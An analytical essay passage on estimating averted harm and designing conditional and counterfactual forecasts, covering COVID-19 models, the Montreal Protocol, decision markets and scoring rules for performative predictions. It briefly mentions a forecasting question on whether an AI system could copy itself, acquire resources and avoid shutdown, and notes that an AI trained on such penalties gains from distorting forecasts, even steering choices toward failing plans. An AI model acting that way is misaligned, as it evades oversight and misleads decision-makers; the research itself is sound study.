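Ten days after Report 9, the Imperial team published *The global impact of COVID-19 and strategies for mitigation and suppression* (2020), with projections for 202 countries. A hostile account in The Daily Economy, *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*, takes the Swedish figures from a spreadsheet that accompanied the Imperial paper. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how easily the virus spreads.

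| Scenario for Sweden | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No response of any kind | 66,393 to 90,157 |
| Distancing by the whole population | 30,434 to 42,473 |
| The same, with extra isolation of the elderly | 16,192 to 33,878 |

Sweden had fewer than 6,000 deaths in the first wave and 13,496 after a year.

The top row is another no-action scenario. It excluded "spontaneous social distancing" as well as official measures, so Sweden's outcome can't test it. The error in the second row is harder to excuse. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* treats that scenario as the closest to Swedish policy and puts its projection at about 35,000 deaths in the first wave, roughly six times the actual number. The scenario already assumed that everyone kept their distance, so voluntary distancing can explain the error only if Swedes cut their contacts by more than it assumed.

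The third row may be a fairer comparison. The Daily Economy says Sweden did not adopt this policy, but the Swedish authorities did advise people over 70 to avoid social contact and banned visits to retirement homes. The row's lowest figure is close to Sweden's toll after a year but nearly three times the toll of the first wave. On all but the most generous reading, the team projected too many deaths for a country without a lockdown. The 3.1 million figure came from a different model, but this overestimate is a reason to suspect that its Y₀ is also too high.

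England provided another test in December 2021, when government advisers suggested that the new Omicron variant might require a fourth lockdown and ministers declined to impose one. The number of patients in hospital was within the range of a scenario in which Omicron was a tenth as severe as the previous variant. The advice had not presented that scenario as credible.

### The world without the Montreal Protocol

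The Montreal Protocol covers the whole planet, so there is no place without it to compare against. Estimates of the harm it averted rely on simulation, as the 3.1 million estimate does, but they have convinced far more people.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, ran an atmospheric model twice, using actual weather up to 2013. The first run used the measured amounts of ozone-destroying gases, and its results closely matched satellite readings. For the second, they assumed that production of the gases kept growing by 3% a year after 1987. By 2013 the ozone hole over Antarctica was about 40% larger in the second run, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled, to about 15%. In that run, a hole also opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Ozone there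 fell below 120 Dobson units, the standard measure of the total ozone overhead, whereas satellites had recorded a minimum of about 230.

The first advantage of this work is that scientists could test the mechanism, partly because the harm had already begun. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a 1982 review by the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual global loss of 5% to 7% if production stayed at its 1977 level. Then the Antarctic hole appeared, and the threat "proved far worse than forecast" (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). Scientists could check their chemistry against the damage.

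Scientists can also measure the gases directly, and well enough to catch cheating. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* reports that one CFC began to decline more slowly after 2012, partly because of new emissions from eastern China. Researchers can use decades of such measurements to check a model year by year, including in unusual winters like that of 2011.

The simulation makes only one assumption about human behaviour, that production would have grown by 3% a year. This looks cautious, since the gases had been increasing by 3.7% to 4% a year before the controls, according to *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*. The assumption is weaker over longer periods. Earlier studies continued the growth to 2065, by which time the ozone layer collapses in their simulations. Chipperfield and colleagues think it unlikely that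 governments would have let the damage grow for so long without acting. Voluntary distancing in Sweden poses the same difficulty, but it matters much less over 26 years of slow industrial growth than over two months of an epidemic.

Estimates also become less certain as they move from atmospheric chemistry to radiation and then to health. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that ultraviolet radiation in the United Kingdom would have been over 14% stronger without the treaty, but they say the effects on health are difficult to quantify. They cite an earlier estimate that the treaty will have prevented about 2 million cases of skin cancer by 2030, which they call very rough.

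### Randomised trials of single measures

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a measure, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck and the comparison group supplies Y₀. Researchers can't randomise a whole pandemic response or an international treaty, but they can sometimes test part of one. According to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, masks were almost the only COVID-19 measure that researchers could assign to individuals at random. Chin and colleagues think trials of other measures were feasible but met resistance.

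Spillover affects trials too. Someone who avoids infection because of a mask can't pass the virus to people in the comparison group, so the trial makes masks look less useful than they are. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals reduces this problem.

Adding up the separate effects of each measure also assumes that each works as well alongside the others as it did alone. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* estimates from observational data that night-time curfews cut transmission by 13%, but warns that a curfew may achieve less where gatherings are already banned. To check whether an estimate depends on one modelling choice, researchers can repeat the analysis under different conditions and see how much the result changes, as this study did with 86 conditions.

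### What estimates of averted AI harm would need

The ozone estimates are more credible than the 3.1 million figure because researchers could check more of what went into Y₀. They can check much less for most harms from AI.

Comparison groups are hard to find. Companies often release a model in many countries at once with the same safeguards, which leaves few places without those safeguards. Some models have weaker safeguards than others, but comparing them can mislead. As with burglary, incidents may move without becoming rarer, because a person whom one model refuses can try another.

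Incident counts are a second weakness, because they are comparable only if incidents are detected and recorded the same way before and after the response. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* describes a study of 13 pandemic measures in which contact tracing appeared to increase transmission, most likely because tracers found cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Similarly, a warning about AI misuse could lead companies and police to look harder and find more of it even as the true amount falls. For the most serious harms, there may be no incidents to count. If no catastrophe happened before or after the response, every difference is zero, and difference-in-differences cannot show whether the response averted one.

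The mechanism is also less well tested. Most harm from AI misuse depends on someone deciding to attempt it and persisting when something goes wrong, whereas chlorine destroys ozone regardless of what people believe. Researchers can test single steps, such as whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task or whether a safeguard blocks the request. But those tests can't measure how many people would have attempted misuse, and Y₀ depends on that number.

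## How should conditional and counterfactual forecasting questions be written and resolved?

Researchers who estimate averted harm after the event have to reconstruct what would have happened without the response. A warner can instead estimate this in advance by restating the warning as two conditional forecasts. For example, "AI will cause a catastrophe unless we regulate it" becomes the probability of a defined catastrophe by 2035 if a named law passes by the end of 2028, and the probability if it doesn't. Writing both forecasts requires the warner to decide how strong the law must be and how much danger would remain if it passed.

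The forecasting platform Metaculus runs conditional pairs, which ask for one forecast if a condition is met and another if it is not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In its example, the parent asked whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child asked whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave a value below $1 trillion a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

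Prediction markets do the same thing with refunds. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes a contract that costs 12 cents and pays $1 if the outcome occurs. If the condition fails, the buyer gets the 12 cents back.

### What the cancelled branch costs

When a platform cancels one branch of a conditional question, it discards a forecast that nobody can check. For example, if governments heed a warning, the platform cancels the "no response" branch, which contained the warner's estimate of the danger.

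Forecasters also have little reason to work on a branch that will probably be cancelled. If a condition has a 5% chance of coming true, research on that branch earns, on average, a twentieth of what it would earn if the question were certain to count. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this problem in a project where people bet on whether published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. The organisers could repeat only a few studies, and traders might neglect the rest. They therefore picked the studies at random and scaled up the payoffs. With a 5% chance of selection, a winning bet pays 20 times as much, so every study is worth the same effort. This works because the organisers set the 5% themselves, but nobody sets the probability that a legislature will pass a law.

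### Why the gap is not the effect of the law

Even perfect conditional forecasts can make a good law look harmful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is hard to control (a dangerous world) and a 70% chance that it is not (a safe world). Legislators notice some signs of danger, so a strict law has an 80% chance of passing in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in a safe one. In a dangerous world, the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the law and 10% with it. In a safe world, it is 1% either way. The table shows the results for 1,000 such worlds.

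| | Law passes | No law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous worlds (300) | 240, with 24 catastrophes | 60, with 12 catastrophes |
| Safe worlds (700) | 140, with 1.4 catastrophes | 560, with 5.6 catastrophes |
| All worlds (1,000) | 380, with 25.4 catastrophes | 620, with 17.6 catastrophes |
| Chance of catastrophe | 6.7% | 2.8% |

Forecasters who don't know which kind of world they live in should therefore say 6.7% given the law and 2.8% without it. A careless reader would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, although it halves the danger wherever there is any. If legislators passed the law in all 1,000 worlds, there would be 37 catastrophes, and if they passed it in none there would be 67. The law's real effect is to cut the risk from 6.7% to 3.7%. (The 6.7% turns up twice by coincidence.)

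This is confounding, because the danger makes both the law and a catastrophe more likely. Most worlds where the law passes are dangerous, so the forecasters are right to report a high P(Y | law), the probability of a catastrophe Y given the law. A legislator needs P(Y | do(law)), the probability of Y if someone imposes the law regardless of the danger.

### The argument over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed since 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy when governments do it. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it does not. If a ticket that pays $1 when troops move costs 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 when troops move and war follows costs 6 cents, the prices imply a 20% chance of war given the move. The slides list "decision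 selection bias" among the possible problems.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* set out the objection in general terms in 2015, and Dynomight has argued it most forcefully. One of Dynomight's examples is a pair of markets on Tesla's share price, one if its board fires Elon Musk and one if it keeps him. The price could be lower in the first market even if firing him would not hurt the company, because traders may think that a board would fire him only if the company were already in trouble, or if its chair had turned against him and might do further damage.

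Dynomight also argues that the problem remains when everyone has promised to obey the market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contracts, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice. But if the truth about coin B comes out before the market closes, a contract on B will either pay $1 or be refunded, so it is worth buying at any price below $1.

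*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes this market, which was set up by Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, but the prices corrected at the end because the truth about coin B became known 24 hours before the market closed.

Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that such prices do mislead, but he attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would avoid it by letting insiders trade and by announcing each decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear that the decision will use facts they lack.

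Dynomight has a version in which the timing is unpredictable. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser settles the market at once, and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out. A refund then remains possible right up to the decision. If traders expect B to stay the more expensive coin until one of these things happens, a fair price p for a B contract satisfies

p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41p)

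which gives about 74 cents. The organiser would then flip the worse coin whenever the market settled first. Hanson's answer is to open a fresh market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins.

Hanson's rules look workable for a company board with a scheduled vote, but they fit poorly with the paired questions that people write about public warnings. A law takes months to pass, legislators may get secret briefings, and a forecaster who gave a number in January can't know what the vote in June will reveal. Dynomight's advice suits these questions better, which is to treat the prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

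### Questions that come closer to cause and effect

Both sides agree that a random decision removes the bias. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests committing to roll two dice and, if both show one, to flip a coin for the policy. Forecasters then give one probability for the case where the coin is flipped and picks the law, and another for the case where it is flipped and picks no law. Two ones come up once in 36 rolls on average, so each forecast can be scored only once in 72. Randomising also gives forecasters better reasons to be honest, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). A government will rarely decide a major safety law by coin flip, but it might use a lottery to choose which hospitals or regions get a new protection first.

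Another approach is to find a condition that affects the response but is unrelated to the risk. Suppose the law has passed, and a court may strike it down because of a procedural error. Forecasters can compare what they expect to happen if the law survives with what they expect if the court strikes it down. The comparison is fair only if the judges ignore the danger and legislators do not pass the law again.

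Question writers can also specify the state of the world just before the decision. Suppose legislators learn about the danger only from a public safety test, which AI systems fail in 90% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones. Legislators pass the law 87.5% of the time after a failure and 12.5% of the time after a pass, so the law still passes in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones, as in the original example. If the question specifies the test result, the remaining gap between the forecasts with and without the law is the law's effect.

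| Question | Chance of catastrophe with the law | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional pair | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| A lottery decides on the law | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| A court may strike down a law that has passed | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| The safety test has failed | 8.1% | 16.1% |
| The safety test has passed | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Only the first row makes the law look harmful. The other rows differ because they describe different sets of worlds. For example, the law does more good after a failed test, because most of those worlds are dangerous. Fixing the test result removes all the confounding only if the result captures everything relevant that legislators know.

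### Rerunning a simulated history

None of these designs helps once the decision is in the past. "How many people would have died if Britain had not locked down?" is a counterfactual question, and no event can resolve it. In a simulation, though, researchers can return to the point of decision and run the alternative.

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, used this idea in its FOCUS programme. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was very little research on how accurately people judge what would have happened when it announced the programme. This mattered because analysts rely on such judgments to draw lessons from past failures.

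Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. In one task, forecasters read a 57-page report on a match in the strategy game Civilization V. The computer controlled every empire, and the Inca had become by far the strongest. The forecasters had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had been dry from the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had rerun the game many times with that change. Thirty superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered about 100 such questions across four simulations.

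Four teams competed, and students training to be intelligence analysts served as the control group. The superforecasters scored 0.6 standard deviations above the students. A team from Raytheon BBN, which had recruited members of the public and given them a structured method, scored 0.37 above. The fourth team did about as well as the students.

The hardest simulation was an invented pandemic called PurplePox. Forecasters saw data from one county and had to say what would have happened across a whole island if schools had closed early. The epidemiologists who had volunteered as advisers also made predictions, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked with the superforecasters, said they were "way off". This is a warning for anyone who plans to settle counterfactual questions with a panel of experts. Such a panel gives another estimate, which may be worse than the forecasts it is supposed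 to grade. (Quartz gives no scores for the epidemiologists, and Mellers was describing a contest that her own side had won.)

In a later experiment by the Raytheon BBN group, reported in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three spent 12 hours on 18 questions about simulated games. Including each person's earlier forecasts in the team's average improved the answers. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about factual outcomes made the answers slightly worse than equal weighting. The differences were small, but they raise the possibility that choosing such a panel by people's record on real events would not select those who are best at judging what would have happened instead.

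Researchers have since built a similar test for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved games of Freeciv, a free game in the style of Civilization, changed one thing and let each copy run on. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine of the 2025 models they compared forecast the altered world better, on average, when told about the change. The forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.36 on the republic questions, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations.

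A simulation tests forecasters on a world whose rules someone wrote. Rerunning it shows how often the Inca prosper without their river, but not what would have happened in that particular game. Skill at such questions may carry over to questions about lockdowns and AI laws, but FOCUS could not test that because no one can rerun real history.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

For real policies, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organisers split people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

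Other outcomes can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. If two of them know that the third always does careful research, they have to do it too to match.

Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers promised prizes to some for accuracy, to others for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and to the rest by lottery. The main measure was in control-group standard deviations, with lower scores being better. The median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes,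 −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the lottery.

In the second study, two teams of proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that year.

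Agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read the same studies can share the same mistake. In this exercise, only the forecast without any new policy could be checked against what happened. Its median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020, and the reported total was just under 379,000. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

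Karger and colleagues' wording is worth copying in part. To avoid confounding, they told forecasters to assume that each policy began immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then don't have to consider the politics behind the policy, but no real event can resolve the question.

However, Karger and colleagues measured each policy against an unconditional forecast, which can hide much of the policy's effect. In the example of the AI law, the unconditional chance of catastrophe is 4.3%, because the law often passes anyway in the worlds where it is needed. Imposing the law lowers the chance to 3.7%, an apparent benefit of 0.6 percentage points, but the true difference between having the law and not having it is 3 points. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest also asking about the outcome if the policy does not begin immediately.

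### Conditional forecasts of AI risk

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring as a way to judge options for reducing threats to humanity. One difficulty is that superforecasters can all be wrong together about AI. In a tournament reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Superforecasters paid to match other superforecasters would have had no reason to move towards the experts' forecasts.

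Deep disagreement is a separate problem because it can weaken the incentive to report honestly. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that markets resolved from participants' own reports reward honesty only if participants share a common prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs before seeing any private evidence. The two sides of the AI debate do not share one. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from both sides. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Under reciprocal scoring, a member of either group matched against the other would score best by reporting a number they thought absurd.

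The study used conditional forecasts to look for the source of the disagreement. Participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on their conditional forecasts, learning the answer to a top question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

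*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), also from the institute, turned the search into a method. An expert starts from a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI, and names an earlier event that would greatly change its probability. The expert then asks what would matter next if that event did or did not happen, so the questions form a tree. Interviews with 24 people produced 75 questions. Superforecasters then estimated the probability of extinction under each answer. By their estimates, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

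Confounding does no harm in a conditional tree, because the aim is to learn which world we are in. In the earlier example, news that the strict law had passed should raise a forecaster's estimate from 4.3% to 6.7%, since it suggests that legislators saw signs of danger. The law's passage is therefore a useful indicator, but the two numbers are a bad guide to whether to vote for the law because the difference between them doesn't isolate its effect.

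### A question pair about hospital attacks

Suppose someone warns that criminals will use AI models to shut down hospitals unless the United States requires independent testing before release. The following pair of questions counts large attacks whether or not AI was involved, because investigators often can't tell. It counts hospitals that turn ambulances away, which outsiders can see even if the law changes what hospitals must report. Forecasters all answer both questions from the same evidence, shortly before the decision on whether to require testing. Secret briefings could still bias the gap between the two forecasts, so it is weaker evidence of the requirement's effect than if a lottery made the decision.

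**Question A:** If a qualifying law is signed between 1 July and 30 September 2027, will a qualifying attack begin in 2028 or 2029?

**Question B:** If no qualifying law is signed between those dates, will a qualifying attack begin in 2028 or 2029?

| Term | Rule for both questions |
|---|---|
| Qualifying law | A US federal statute that bans the public release of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until a body independent of its developer has tested its hacking ability. The ban must apply by 1 January 2028. Executive orders and state laws do not count. |
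| Qualifying attack | One intrusion, or several by the same group within seven days, that makes at least 20 US hospitals turn ambulances away for 24 hours or more. |
| Forecasts | Forecasters lock both answers on 30 June 2027, after the organisers send everyone the same summary of recent attacks and the bill's progress. |
| Source for the law | The text and signing date on Congress.gov. |
| Source for the attack | Public statements by the US Department of Health and Human Services or the hospitals' owners, published by 31 March 2030. |
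| Fallback | If those statements conflict or leave the number of hospitals unclear, three hospital security specialists, named before the question opens, decide by majority from all public evidence. They judge only whether the attack met the definition. If most of them cannot tell, the organisers cancel the question. |
| Scoring | The organisers give a Brier score to the question whose condition held and cancel the other. |
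| Early or late laws | If a qualifying law is signed before 1 July 2027, the organisers cancel both questions. A law signed after 30 September 2027 leaves Question B in force, so the pair compares acting that summer with not acting then. |

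## Can forecasters be scored fairly when their forecasts change the outcome?

Forecasters who submit their final answers in June about hospital attacks may influence the legislators who vote on the testing law in July. This makes the forecasters hard to score fairly, because there may be no correct forecast to reward, and even when there is one, they may expect a better score from giving a different number.

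### Forecasts with no correct value

Suppose a large outbreak will certainly happen unless officials order social distancing, which would certainly prevent it. The officials give the order whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. If a forecaster announces 80%, they act and there is no outbreak. If the forecaster announces 30%, they don't act and the outbreak happens. Any forecast of 50% or less makes the true probability 100%, and any higher forecast makes it 0%.

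Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give this example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They call a forecast correct if it equals the probability that it brings about, F = P(Y | do(F)), which makes it a fixed point. This example has no fixed point, so any forecast will be wrong.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that this kind of feedback made accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the number they hear. Suppose the risk is 80% when the forecast is 0%, and falls steadily to 20% when the forecast is 100%. Announcing 50% then produces a risk of exactly 50%. No forecast is correct in the officials' example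 because they switch from no response to a full response at 50%.

Even a correct forecast can be a poor warning. Suppose a risk would be 80% if nobody was worried, but is 50% once people react to the forecast. A forecast of 50% is then correct, but people who hear only that number won't know the risk would be 80% if nobody was worried.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that even when no single number is correct, a forecaster with many similar cases can always stay calibrated by randomising, however abruptly people react. In the officials' example, the forecaster could toss a coin between announcing 50% and 51%. Outbreaks would follow about half of the announcements, so the record would look excellent. But an outbreak would follow every 50% and none would follow a 51%, a perfectly predictable pattern that the stated probabilities would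 not reflect. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts of this kind may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests that an AI system built to answer questions should report a set of probabilities that must stay right however people narrow it down and act on it. For the officials, that set would contain only 0% and 100%, which is accurate but doesn't help them decide.

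### One forecast for each decision

A correct answer becomes possible again if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each choice the officials could make. The forecaster says the chance of an outbreak is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The officials choose distancing, and both statements remain true.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. Suppose the 100% figure frightens people into staying at home without an order. The risk without an order then depends on what the forecaster said about it, and the original problem returns. If we know only which things influence which, and not how strongly, Boeken and colleagues prove that nothing weaker than this condition can guarantee a correct forecast. (They also assume that nothing else drives both the action and the outcome, which would be confounding.)

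A forecaster can sometimes keep a forecast from changing its own correct answer by adding conditions, for example by forecasting the risk "if there is no order and people travel as usual". The no-action scenario in Imperial College's Report 9 had a condition like this, so public alarm could not change the correct answer for that scenario.

### Why honesty can cost points

Suppose a health minister has to choose between two plans for containing an outbreak. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The minister will pick whichever plan a forecaster rates more likely to succeed, and the forecaster will then get a Brier score for the forecast on that plan.

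An honest forecaster says 50% and 25%. The minister picks A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B. The minister picks B, and the expected penalty is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19

The forecaster gets a better score by lying, but the lie halves the chance of containing the outbreak. Nobody catches the lie because nobody tries plan A. Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

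We can see why the lie pays by splitting the expected penalty into two parts. If f is the forecast and p is the true probability,

expected penalty = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The squared term is the forecaster's error, and p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is. Forecasters usually can't control that unpredictability, but here they can reduce it by steering the minister towards a plan that will probably fail. If the plan were certain to fail, their expected penalty would be zero, the lowest possible.

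Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this problem when the decision-maker always picks the best-looking option. Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result about ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast for the chosen action and what happened next. They assume the organisers know that forecasts affect the outcome only through the chosen action, but not how the decision-maker turns forecasts into choices. Under those conditions, the only ordinary rules that can guarantee that an honest forecaster expects the best score are trivial ones, such as giving everybody the same score.

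The proof constructs a decision-maker who rewards lying. Suppose the minister picks plan B only if the forecaster gives A 40% or less and B 40% or more. Saying 40% for both plans gets B chosen, and the expected penalty is 0.21, still lower than the 0.25 for honesty. This time even the forecast for the plan that the minister tries is wrong, since B's true chance is 25%. Lying still has the lower expected penalty if the minister ignores the forecasts a third of the time and picks a plan at random, at about 0.22 compared with 0.24 for honesty.

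### Understating likely dangers and overstating unlikely ones

Scoring a single public probability raises similar problems, even when a correct one exists. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecast has been made. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest in this sense.

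For a yes-or-no event and a Brier score, calculus gives the size of the error. Let p now be the probability that the forecast f brings about, and let s be how much p changes for each one-point rise in f. For a self-defeating warning, s is negative. Unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

f − p = s(f − ½)

Suppose a disaster is certain if the forecaster announces a 0% risk, and each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the actual risk by half a point. The honest forecast is about 67%, but the best-scoring one is 62.5%, which leaves the actual risk at about 69%. By understating the risk, the forecaster makes the disaster more likely and so easier to predict.

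When a disaster is unlikely, the incentive is reversed, and forecasters score better by exaggerating the risk. If the risk starts at 40% and each percentage point in the forecast lowers it by 0.4 points, the honest forecast is about 29%, but the best-scoring one is 33%. The exaggerated forecast lowers the actual risk to 27%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Forecasters gain little from these distortions. In the first example, the expected penalty falls from 0.222 to 0.219, which would tempt few people to mislead the public about a disaster. The gain matters more for an AI system trained to minimise this kind of penalty.

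Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar result but counts experts as honest if they report the probability as it stood before the forecast. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability drifts towards the forecast, and in the other, extreme forecasts push it towards 50%. No strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the expert's best strategy in either model, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

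Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the organisers like, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. An expert might earn millions when the probability is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near one half. No rule can bring the forecast this close to honesty when there are three or more possible outcomes.

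The result for prediction markets is more encouraging. If each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles close to a fixed point, because no single trader can do much to change the outcome. A famous expert whose warning alone can change policy has more reason to distort their forecast than one of a thousand anonymous traders.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Researchers have found several ways around the impossibility theorem, each using something an ordinary scoring rule lacks. The table shows four of them applied to the minister's choice. The lie is again a forecast of 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B.

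| Method | Honest forecaster expects | Liar expects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 0.19 | Nothing extra |
| Random choice, with weights | Penalty of 0.4375 | Penalty of 0.5275 | Sometimes taking the worse plan |
| Payment by result | Payment of 0.50 | Payment of 0.25 | An agreed value for every outcome |
| Distance from the resulting probability | Penalty of 0 | Penalty of 0 | Repeated trials |
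| Competition with an honest rival | 0 | Loss of 0.09 | A rival who knows as much |

#### Choosing at random

The minister could usually follow the forecasts but leave some chance of taking the other plan. The organisers then divide the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the plan that the minister took. Replication Markets similarly scaled up the payoffs for its randomly chosen studies. Each plan then counts equally on average, whichever one the minister is more likely to take, so the forecaster can no longer gain by steering the choice. The average penalty for an honest forecast is 0.25 for A plus 0.1875 for B, while the lie raises the penalty for A to 0.34 and leaves the penalty for B unchanged.

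*Securities Based Decision Markets* notes that the choice can heavily favour the better-looking plan, so long as forecasters trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. Taking plan B 5% of the time would lower the chance of success only from 50% to 48.75%. The loss is much greater when one option is disastrous. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Making the terrible option very rare doesn't solve this, because if it is chosen one time in a million, the penalty must be multiplied by a million.

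#### Paying by result

The organisers can instead give the forecaster a share of the minister's gain. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the forecaster wants the minister to pick plan A, which is more likely to succeed. Reporting honest probabilities would achieve that, but so would reporting 90% for A and 10% for B, so the payment rewards good advice without requiring accurate probabilities.

Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two plans, or the forecaster will again prefer the predictable one. The organisers therefore need to know in advance roughly how large those differences are. They must also put a value on every outcome, including the cost of the response. If they count only the disasters avoided, forecasters will score best by always recommending the most drastic precautions.

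Some forecasters have a stake in the decision. A security company, for example, may warn of attacks and also sell protection against them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules that account for such a stake.

#### Scoring only the error

Since the trouble comes from the p(1 − p) part of the penalty, the organisers could score only the squared error. But they don't know p, so they need repeated cases to estimate it. If n hospitals try a plan and a share m of them succeed, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is

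(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the part of the gap expected from luck. For example, if 6 out of 10 hospitals succeed after a forecast of 50%, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many sets of trials would approach the true squared error. The method requires at least two cases for each action the decision-maker takes.

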